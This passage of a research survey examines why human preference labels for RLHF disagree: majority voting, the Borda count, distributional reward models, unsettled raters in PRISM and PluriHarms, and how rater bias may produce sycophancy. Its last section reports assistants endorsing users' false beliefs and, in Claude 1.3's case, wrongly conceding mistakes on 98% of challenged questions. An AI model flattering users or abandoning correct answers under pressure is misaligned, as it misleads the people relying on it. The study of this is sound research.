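Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to list the causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then classified another 50 pairs from each. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

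| Cause | What raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | Which reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the user already knows | 10% | 10% |
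| Safety | Whether an answer is acceptable | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | How to decline | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | Whether a mistake is there, or how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

One underspecified prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server in the first person, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. The share of disagreements with each cause depends on the prompts as well as the raters. MultiPref includes prompts that Anthropic collected to test for harmful answers, which helps explain why refusals cause a much larger share of disagreements there than in HelpSteer2.

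Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences, rather than rater errors, cause most of the disagreements. The table supports this only in part. They inferred the causes from the prompts and answers, and agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.6). The last row covers mistakes in the answers, such as invented facts, but no row covers careless slips by raters. If a tired rater picks at random between a long answer and a short one, the pair looks like a disagreement about length. The classification shows that most diverging pairs offer a legitimate reason to disagree, but not how many raters disagreed for that reason.

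### How a split becomes a certainty

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B. If the developer trains on every label, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a lead of $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ and predicts that B will win 40% of the time. If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the dataset contains a single label for A, as it would if everyone had preferred A, and that label puts no upper limit on A's lead.

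A reward model averages over many similar pairs, so the effect of majority voting depends on the size of the panel. If the same 60/40 split recurs from pair to pair, a majority of three random raters favours A on 65% of the pairs, a majority of five on 68%, and a majority of 101 on 98%. The fitted reward gap grows from 0.41 with single-rater labels to 0.61, 0.77 and 3.9. This amplification is useful when the minority labels are random mistakes, but here it removes labels that accurately reported the raters' tastes.

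Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model on each dataset, once with majority labels and once with every individual label. The table shows the average probability each reward model gave to the answer it scored higher on new pairs.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
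|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rater opposed the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most raters saw a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Raters diverged | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Raters had significant preferences both ways | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

On MultiPref, the reward models were as confident about pairs that divided the raters as about pairs they agreed on. Training on all labels made the models less confident about every kind of pair, not just the divisive ones. The models failed to learn from the text which pairs would divide people. The Bradley-Terry formula would have allowed lower confidence on just those pairs, since it can express a 60/40 split as a small difference in reward.

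An AI judge did no better. When Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to compare the MultiPref answers, it picked a winner on 74% of the diverging pairs and 73% of the pairs with agreement. Replacing human labels with AI labels would therefore not recover the lost disagreement.

### The Borda count

Even a reward model that fits every label perfectly has to combine the preferences of people who want different things. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but that the reward model never sees, such as a rater's identity or the instructions the rater received. Random flips don't change the ranking of answers by average win rate when developers compare all pairs equally often. Siththaranjan et al. prove that this ranking also holds under hidden context. Voting theorists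 call an answer's average win rate its Borda count.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Nobody makes a mistake.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

The best Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first, 0.3 ahead of A, although 60% of raters rank A above everything else. It predicts that B will win 58% of its comparisons with A, but B wins only 40%. More labels will not correct this. If the developer removes C, only A and B are left to compare, and A leads by 0.41. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can pass over a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option head-to-head, as A does here.

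The result also depends on how often the developer samples C. If A and B are equally common among the sampled answers, B takes the lead once C makes up more than a fifth of them. C can reach that share without being a popular idea because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, a language model often produces many paraphrases of one answer, and each counts as a separate opponent. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups in which raising the third answer's share from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two comes first.

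Raters who understand the rule can exploit it. If the 60% falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average win rate drops to 0.4 and A comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

The Borda count also ignores much of how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and sometimes mentions the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and would rather read something else. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from the information and 20% gain 20 units, users gain 3.2 units on average. But if each rater always picks the answer they prefer, answers that mention the grant lose 80% of their comparisons with answers that don't. If the low-income students gained only 1 unit, users would lose 0.6 units on average, but the labels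 would be the same. No algorithm can distinguish the two cases using the labels, however many it receives.

The average reward and the Borda count give the same ranking if each person's departures from the average behave like random noise, with the same distribution for every answer and no link between answers. Differences in taste then act like the random errors that the standard model assumes. A preference for short answers violates this condition because it raises a rater's reward for every short answer at once.

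### What anonymous labels cannot reveal

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows why a developer cannot find the groups by studying anonymous forced choices more closely. In each of the three populations below, A wins half its comparisons with B.

| Population | Two different raters disagree | The same rater disagrees with an earlier label | Raters who abstain if they can |
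|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater's preference varies from one occasion to the next | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half the raters always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Every rater thinks the answers are equal | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Only the first two columns of behaviour involve forced choices, and a dataset with one label per rater contains only the first column. A developer could average out the noise in the first population, offer different answers to different people in the second, and leave the third population's pair out of training. With anonymous labels, the developer has no basis for choosing among these options.

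Asking the same rater again separates stable tastes from passing ones. If $D_{\text{different}}$ is the chance that two raters disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ the chance that one rater's two labels disagree, then

$$\tau = 2\,(D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}})$$

measures lasting disagreement between people, from 0 in the first population to 1 in the second. This works only if a rater's second label doesn't simply repeat the first from memory. An option to abstain or declare a tie identifies the third population. MultiPref allowed ties, but four different people labelled each pair, so its labels for a pair cannot separate lasting disagreement from noise.

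Rater identities also help by linking labels on different pairs. MultiPref's raters labelled about 225 pairs each, enough to check whether someone who chose the short answer once tends to do so again. Shirali and colleagues show that even two labels from each rater allow a partial correction to DPO that moves the result closer to the average reward. Labels from every group on every pair would allow an exact correction, but it would learn only from pairs on which all the groups agree. Shirali and colleagues prove that no exact correction of this type can use the other pairs. A developer who wants to use all the data has to train a separate reward model for each group.

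Rankings of three or more answers contain more information than their pairs taken separately. Suppose half the raters in one population rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. In another population, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly in both populations. But B is everyone's second choice in the first population, while in the second it is the first choice of half the raters and the last choice of the rest. One complete ranking from each rater would show the difference. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) give the general result that pairwise labels alone do not identify the mix of preferences among raters, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. InstructGPT's raters produced such rankings, but fitting a reward model to the pairs within them discards this information.

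### Reward models that predict a spread

Distributional reward models give each answer a range of scores instead of one. In a version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer, and the probability that A beats B is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is Thurstone's model with a separate spread for each answer. A large spread means that the answer's value depends on something the model can't see.

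They tested it on Anthropic's assistant data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The text explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the two combined. This drop revealed the conflict, even though the model had no information about which instructions each rater had followed.

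Using the spread of predicted scores can also make a system more cautious. One test used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and measured how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one. An ordinary reward model did so on 25% of the prompts. A distributional model that outputs probabilities over a fixed set of scores did so on 32% when each answer was judged by its average score. When each answer was judged by the bottom 1% of its range instead, the rate fell to 13%, and accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

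Zhang and colleagues adapted the idea to MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Their mean-and-spread model learns from which response won, whether the preference was slight or significant, and ties. They also trained a classifier to predict how raters' scores would be distributed from 1 to 5. The detection score in the table is the chance that a model rates a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random pair on which raters agreed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

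| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66% | 0.46 | 68% | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 65% | 0.44 | 68% | 0.49 |
| Mean and spread, winners only | 53% | 0.55 | 57% | 0.57 |
| Mean and spread, with ties and strength | 66% | 0.62 | 68% | 0.58 |
| Classifier of 1-to-5 scores | – | – | 66% | 0.65 |

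The best distributional models improved detection by about 0.16 with little or no loss of accuracy. They still misjudge more than a third of such comparisons, too many for a developer to rely on them to decide which labels reflect taste. The version trained only on winners did poorly, which fits the limits of pairwise data. A win rate of 69% could come from a gap of 0.5 and a combined spread of 1, or from a gap of 5 and a combined spread of 10. Labels that record ties and strength of preference help to distinguish these cases.

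Another approach is to train several reward models and weight them so that, for each pair of answers, the weighted share of models that score one answer higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. In the example with A, B and C, two reward functions weighted 60 to 40 reproduce every win rate, which no single function can. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proves that a small set can always come close, although finding a perfect match is computationally hard in general. The reward functions need not correspond to real groups of raters, because different groups can produce the same win rates.

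### Is the single reward the mistake?

Zhang and colleagues think most diverging labels accurately record what different people want. On this view, the error lies in using a model that can represent only one reward, and cleaning the labels makes that error worse. The Pell Grant example supports this view because the majority's labels were accurate, yet the resulting chatbot still failed the students who most needed its help.

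Others reply that somebody has to combine the preferences. A chatbot often doesn't know which group a user belongs to, and Shirali and colleagues add that a common policy may be preferable where truth or safety matters more than individual taste. They favour the average reward over the Borda count. Their argument relies on labels determining each person's rewards only up to an additive constant. A rule such as "maximise the reward of the worst-off group" depends on how those unknown constants differ between groups, whereas a weighted average of rewards gives the same ranking whatever the constants are. But a developer cannot work out the average reward from anonymous labels alone.

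The Borda count needs only pairwise labels. Halpern and colleagues describe it as favouring broadly acceptable answers over ones that a narrow majority loves and everyone else dislikes. In the example, B is such a compromise because nobody ranks it last. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that giving full weight to strong feelings could be dangerous if it lets a small group with extreme preferences decide.

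The usual objection is that compromise produces blandness. Shirali and colleagues illustrate it with three equally large groups of readers. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. However, a medium summary beats a short or long one only 50.3% of the time, so the labels make the three lengths look almost equally good. This hides the strong preferences more than it promotes the compromise.

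*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defends standard practice on different grounds. It proves that if each pair has one label, or one majority label, the reward model gives the highest score to the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. With majority labels, the reward model in effect ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, a voting method called the Copeland rule. In the running example, a majority vote among enough raters would put A first.

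With one label per pair, the guarantee applies to the recorded labels, which may not match the population's preferences. If a different random rater labels each pair in the example, A wins both its comparisons 36% of the time, B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and the labels are circular the remaining 24%. The reward model is therefore more likely to rank B first than A, the population's actual Condorcet winner. Xiao and colleagues also show that RLHF fails a fairness condition they propose for populations with several groups.

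Much of this dispute depends on whether one answer has to serve everyone. Length and format are the two most common causes of disagreement in HelpSteer2, but a chatbot can ask users what they want or follow their instructions, so averaging their tastes is often unnecessary. A decision about whether to help with a dangerous request affects people other than the user, so the developer needs a common rule. Calling the minority's labels noise only hides the fact that the developer has chosen a rule.

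An uncertainty budget for rater error assumes a true reward and limits how far the labels may depart from it, so it does not describe disagreements over taste. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B because their tastes differ. Treating the minority's labels as errors means assuming a flip rate of 40%. The correction for random flips then changes A's win rate to $(0.6 - 0.4)/(1 - 0.8) = 1$, as though everyone had preferred A. A more cautious analyst might use the same budget to conclude that the better answer is unknown, and ask for more careful labels, but careful raters would still split 60/40.

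The developer instead has to decide how much weight to give each group. A budget could still limit something else, such as how far the raters' mix of tastes may differ from the users'. An error budget is also still appropriate when a rater overlooks a false statement in an answer. Mistakes in the answers were a factor in 14% of the diverging pairs that Zhang's team classified in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, but a developer cannot identify these pairs from the labels alone.

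## No settled opinion: inconsistent raters in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often have no opinion about the answers, or form one only when asked. Unlike raters who make mistakes or have minority tastes, these raters have no stable preference for a reward model to estimate, whether it pools all raters or fits each group separately.

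Their argument draws on survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question at different times often gave almost unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. This helps explain why "90% survival" and "10% mortality" lead to different choices although they describe the same odds.

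### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four categories without sharp boundaries. In each example below, one rater scored the same reply more than once on a scale from 1 to 100.

| Category | What lies behind the response | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
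| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A confusing task or an inattentive rater | A reply that only repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not yet firm | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 | Train on it |

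The researchers couldn't observe what raters were thinking, so they inferred the categories from the content. They couldn't think of a preference that would lead a rater to score the same greeting both 10 and 100. The reply about Kanye West could seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. A score of 1 was right for the reply that repeated the user's message, so they assumed the rater hadn't read it properly the other time.

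### Repeated replies in PRISM

The examples come from a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to chat with 21 language models. Raters scored each reply on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and recorded a number they couldn't see. They scored up to four models' replies to their opening message, then two replies per turn from the model they had scored highest.

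Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where a rater scored nearly identical content at least 15 points apart, roughly one standard deviation of a rater's score differences. They found 136 among 683 candidate pairs, or 20%. When they required exactly the same message, reply and model, 44 cases remained, with an average difference of 35 points. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference.

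The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks or similar content as non-attitudes. This result partly follows from their method, because they chose the category by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. They also selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the breakdown doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among all labels.

Some of the differences may have ordinary causes. The filter didn't require the two scores to come from different turns, so a rater may have scored two identical replies side by side. When the scores came from different conversations, the reply may have suited one conversation better, or appeared alongside better replies in one of them. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds noise to each person's scores.

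Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to 56% of similar pairs. That figure appears to come from a much larger pool in their robustness checks, which has 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, 55% of them in conflict. The pool averages about 31 pairs per rater, but raters sent only about 20 messages each, so most of the pairs are probably different replies to a single message. A rater may have good reason to score those replies differently.

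### Similar prompts in PluriHarms

The second dataset contains ratings of users' requests instead of models' replies. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people in the United States to score the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful a helpful and accurate answer would be. The study had already excluded eight other people who failed attention checks. Each rater scored each prompt only once, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores on seven pairs of similar prompts.

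They judged three of these pairs to be the same request in different words. On these, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points.

| Requests judged equivalent | Scores more than 30 points apart | Mean score, first wording | Mean score, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24% | 79.6 | 64.7 |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 22% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
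| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5% | 6.2 | 6.2 |

About as many raters changed their scores sharply on the app prompts as on the reactor prompts. The changes nearly cancelled out on the app prompts but moved the average by 15 points on the reactor prompts. Averaging over more raters would remove the inconsistency on the app prompts but not the shift on the reactor prompts.

It is less certain that the wording caused the changes. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and others might disagree. The first reactor prompt mentions ignoring alarms, while the second mentions maximising power output, which could sound less like sabotage. Li and colleagues also created their prompts by rewriting each original request at 11 levels of harm, so two close variants may differ in harm by design. Nobody scored the same prompt twice, so there is no way to tell how many raters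 would have changed their scores by 30 points with no change in wording.

For the other four pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues expected one prompt to score higher. On 8% of these comparisons, the rater scored the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. One rater gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. The main figure for PluriHarms, 36% inconsistent pairs, is harder to interpret because it counts any difference of at least 15 points on any of the seven pairs. In 106 of the 240 cases counted as inconsistent, the rater gave a clearly higher score to the prompt that the researchers also considered more harmful.

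### Why it matters if unsettled raters lean the same way

Suppose a share $u$ of the labels comes from raters with no opinion, who choose answer A with probability $q$, while everyone else chooses A with probability $p$. A's recorded win rate is

$$(1-u)\,p + u\,q.$$

Suppose 30% of raters have no opinion ($u = 0.3$) and 60% of the rest prefer A ($p = 0.6$). If the raters without an opinion toss a coin, their error is random, and A stays ahead with 57% of the choices, the same share as with a flip rate of 15%. If they instead choose B 80% of the time, perhaps because it is longer, their error is systematic. A then gets only 48% of the choices, and the reward model scores B higher.

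To look for a lean in PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and the researchers kept only the theme labels on which all three agreed. For each theme in which a rater had scored at least five prompts, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of the rater's scores, drawn at random}}.$$

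A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores within a theme are as scattered as a random selection of their scores. Most raters had an average ratio below 1. The researchers split the raters at the median ratio and found that the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. The correlation between a rater's ratio and mean harm score was −0.65. The researchers concluded that raters with unsettled opinions tend to be more permissive.

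The 13 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, although the abstract presents them as the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters. The mean for all raters is midway between the means of the two halves, so removing the less consistent half raises it by only about 6.6 points.

Filtering also changed some verdicts. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The published figure of 18.6% roughly matches the sum of the two counts. Li and colleagues had also chosen borderline prompts, with 64% at the three middle levels of harm, where a small shift in scores can change the majority.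 Dropping a random half of the raters would also change some of these verdicts, but the simulation did not include that comparison.

### The random-utility reply

In a random-utility model, such as Thurstone's or Bradley-Terry, a person's choice can vary from one occasion to the next. If a rater chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, the Bradley-Terry model scores A higher than B by $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. On this view, the rater has a weak preference that is worth learning, and its strength can be estimated from how inconsistent the rater's choices are.

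Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reply for constructed preferences, as long as the variation comes from giving different weight to legitimate considerations. But they object that the same win rate can come from features that a reward model shouldn't learn. For example, suppose a rater always chooses A when it appears first, and half the time when it appears second. If the order is random, this rater also chooses A in 75% of comparisons. If the interface always shows A first, the rate rises to 100%.

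They also object that random-utility models do not separate weak preferences from non-attitudes. This matters less when a rater without an opinion guesses at random, because the guesses imply a reward gap of zero, which is a reasonable summary of having no preference. It matters more when such a rater follows a habit or a cue.

### Does the ratio measure unsettled opinions?

The inconsistency ratio may partly reflect where raters draw the line between harmless and harmful. Suppose two raters score every prompt either 0 or 100 and would never change a score. The 150 prompts are split equally between mild, moderate and severe, and one theme is half moderate and half severe. The strict rater gives 100 to every prompt in the theme, so the scores there don't vary and the ratio is 0. The permissive rater gives 100 only to severe prompts, so the theme's scores are half 0 and half 100, and the ratio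 is above 1. The permissive rater looks inconsistent, even though both raters' opinions are equally settled.

This could produce at least part of the correlation in PluriHarms. The less consistent half of raters was also more permissive on average, so filtering them out underrepresents one side of what may be a real disagreement, like the stable differences in taste between MultiPref's raters. Filtering may have a smaller effect on demographic balance. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower harm scores, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits barely predicted the inconsistency ratio.

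The results also don't carry over directly to preference labels. If one rater scores every prompt 13 points lower than another, both still rank the prompts the same way and would make the same pairwise choices. A shift in scores matters for a safety filter with a fixed threshold, but it changes a reward model fitted to comparisons only if it affects some answers more than others. Scores can also miss preferences that a comparison would reveal. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs whose responses had equal helpfulness scores. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would produce a better reward model.

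### Repeating, rewording and reversing

A developer can learn more by asking raters the same question twice. The table shows how often different raters would choose the same answer both times if they didn't remember their first choice.

| Rater | Same question again | Question reworded | Answers in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a firm preference | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Prefers A 75% of the time | 63% | 63% | 63% |
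| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first answer | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Follows a cue that the rewording reverses | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Misreads the criterion in the same way every time | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The plain repeat is the baseline for the other two tests. Rewording matters only if it makes raters change their choices more often than they do on a plain repeat, and PluriHarms cannot provide that comparison. A plain repeat is not enough by itself, because a rater with no opinion who always picks the first answer will pass it.

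Few studies ask raters to make the same pairwise choice twice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to repeat 75 comparisons of chatbot answers to their own questions. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If these were all two-way choices of equal difficulty, raters would have picked their usual answer 80% of the time, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. They repeated 74% of their strong preferences but only 59% of their slight ones. Although the sample is small, this fits the random-utility view, which predicts that choices vary more when the answers are close. The paper used only the strong preferences to train and test its reward model.

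*HelpSteer2-Preference* reports a 5.1% difference in how often raters preferred the first and second responses. Raters may have favoured the response they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Showing raters each pair in both orders would distinguish these explanations. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) describes a test of this kind, in which human raters judged 15 pairs in both orders and each rater received a bias score.

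Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers repeat 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. Repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling job. But if a rater who makes the same choice 80% of the time gets only 20 repeats, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way. Twenty repeats are enough to identify very erratic raters but not to rank the rest, though developers can use the pooled results to help set an uncertainty budget.

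### Consistently answering a different question

Suppose a developer asks which reply is more helpful to someone who has just lost a job. One reply explains how to claim benefits, and the other offers sympathy. The developer means practical help, but a rater takes "helpful" to mean comforting and chooses the sympathetic reply. The rater would make the same choice next week, or with the replies in reverse order. Asking instead which reply "assists the user effectively" would not change the choice if the rater understands that phrase the same way.

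All three tests compare a rater's choices with other choices by the same person, so they cannot detect an error that affects every choice equally. A rater who always gives comforting replies extra credit makes this kind of error, as did the raters who favored long replies because they mistook length for thoroughness. Filtering by consistency would keep this rater, and might remove someone who understood the question but found the two replies almost equally good.

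Raters who are consistent with themselves can still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale. When they saw some pairs again after a delay, in reverse order, every new score was within one point of the old one. Different raters agreed only weakly about similarity of meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. For similarity of form, alpha was 0.61. Stable raters who disagree may have different standards or may understand "meaning" differently, and one cannot tell which from repeated ratings.

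Ghafouri and colleagues suggest testing for differential item functioning, which means looking for items that groups of raters answer differently even though the groups otherwise judge alike. This can expose a misreading that is common in one group but not in another. If every group misreads the criterion in the same way, the developer has to interview raters about how they understood it or include comparisons where the intended criterion clearly favours one answer.

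## Favouring agreement: how rater bias makes models sycophantic

Raters who consistently overrate comforting replies may be one source of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants judged an argument more harshly if the user claimed to dislike it, and they often dropped a correct answer when the user questioned it. When challenged, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions.

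Human feedback had shaped all five assistants, but so had other kinds of training. Sharma and colleagues therefore checked whether the labels themselves favoured agreement.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's assistant data and asked GPT-4 to compare the two answers on 23 qualities, including truthfulness, empathy, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. For each quality $i$, they set $\phi_i$ to 1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if B had more, and 0 if the two were alike. They then fitted

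$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big).$$

This is a Bradley-Terry model in which the reward gap is a weighted sum of the differences between two answers on each quality. The weight $\alpha_i$ estimates the effect of one quality when the two answers are alike in all the others. If agreeable answers won only because they were friendlier or better written, the effect would appear in the weights on those qualities rather than in the weight on agreement.

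Agreement with the user was among the most influential qualities, though no single quality moved a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points from 50%. A 56% chance corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. The raters also favoured truthful answers. The fitted model predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. When Sharma and colleagues refitted it without a sixth of the pairs, or without one of the qualities, agreement remained among the most influential qualities, although assertiveness sometimes ranked first.

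An important gap in the analysis is that its model has one weight for agreement, whether the user is right or wrong. A positive weight could therefore come entirely from cases where the user was right and agreeing served them well.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two cases. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to rate how far each answer endorsed it, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They examined Anthropic's data, votes by Chatbot Arena users, and Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons by people in five countries. The last column below is calculated from their figures and leaves out pairs whose answers were equally agreeable.

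| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Win rate of the more agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic assistant | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

These figures do not control for other qualities, so part of the lead may exist because the more agreeable answers were better in other ways. The breakdown by whether the user's claim was valid is more informative. In Anthropic's data, raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim, but by only 3.4 points when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In Chatbot Arena, the leads were 14.2 and 23.4 points respectively. Community Alignment's raters favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points when the user made an invalid moral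 claim.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakens the simple claim that raters generally reward flattery. The Chatbot Arena result still fits that claim for one kind of question. Raters also seem to favour some forms of agreement over others. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice and found more emotional validation and more indirect language in the preferred ones, but no difference in how often they accepted the user's framing of the problem.

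### The average log-odds of agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a rater bias of only a few points towards agreement changes the reward model, and how that change then affects the model trained on it.

They consider a prompt that reveals a false belief, such as a question about whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, followed by "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." Some possible answers agree with the user and the rest correct the mistake. Write $y_1$ for an agreeing answer and $y_0$ for a correcting one, each drawn at random from the answers of its kind that the language model gives before preference training. Their bias statistic is

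$$B = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_0}\big[F^{-1}\big(P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0)\big)\big].$$

The inverse link function $F^{-1}$ converts a win rate into the reward gap that would produce it. In the Bradley-Terry model, that gap is the log-odds, so $B$ is the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one. If raters choose the agreeing answer 56% of the time on every such pair, $B$ is 0.24.

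If some reward reproduces every win rate, then with unlimited labels the fitted gap for each pair equals the log-odds for that pair:

$$\hat r(y_1) - \hat r(y_0) = F^{-1}\big(P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0)\big).$$

Averaging both sides shows that the mean reward of agreeing answers minus the mean reward of correcting ones equals $B$. The reward model therefore favours agreement on average exactly when the raters' average log-odds do.

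A high win rate for agreement does not guarantee this. Suppose the language model gives ten agreeing answers and one correcting answer. Raters choose nine of the agreeing answers over the correction 60% of the time, but choose the tenth, which is offensive, only 1% of the time. The average win rate for agreement is 0.54. The log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth, so

$$B = \frac{9 \times 0.405 - 4.595}{10} = -0.09.$$

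Agreeing answers can win nine comparisons narrowly, lose one by a wide margin, and still have the lower mean reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen even when agreeing answers win arbitrarily close to 100% of comparisons.

Random errors can reverse this sign. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, the recorded win rates become 0.58 for the nine and 0.11 for the tenth, and the average log-odds rise to +0.08. Symmetric flips shrink large gaps most, and the large gap here counted against agreement. A developer who measures $B$ on noisy labels could therefore find a bias towards agreement in raters who, by this measure, have the opposite bias.

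If no reward reproduces the win rates, the mean reward gap can differ from $B$. For the Bradley-Terry model, Shapira and colleagues prove that

$$\text{mean reward gap} \;\geq\; B - \frac{e}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

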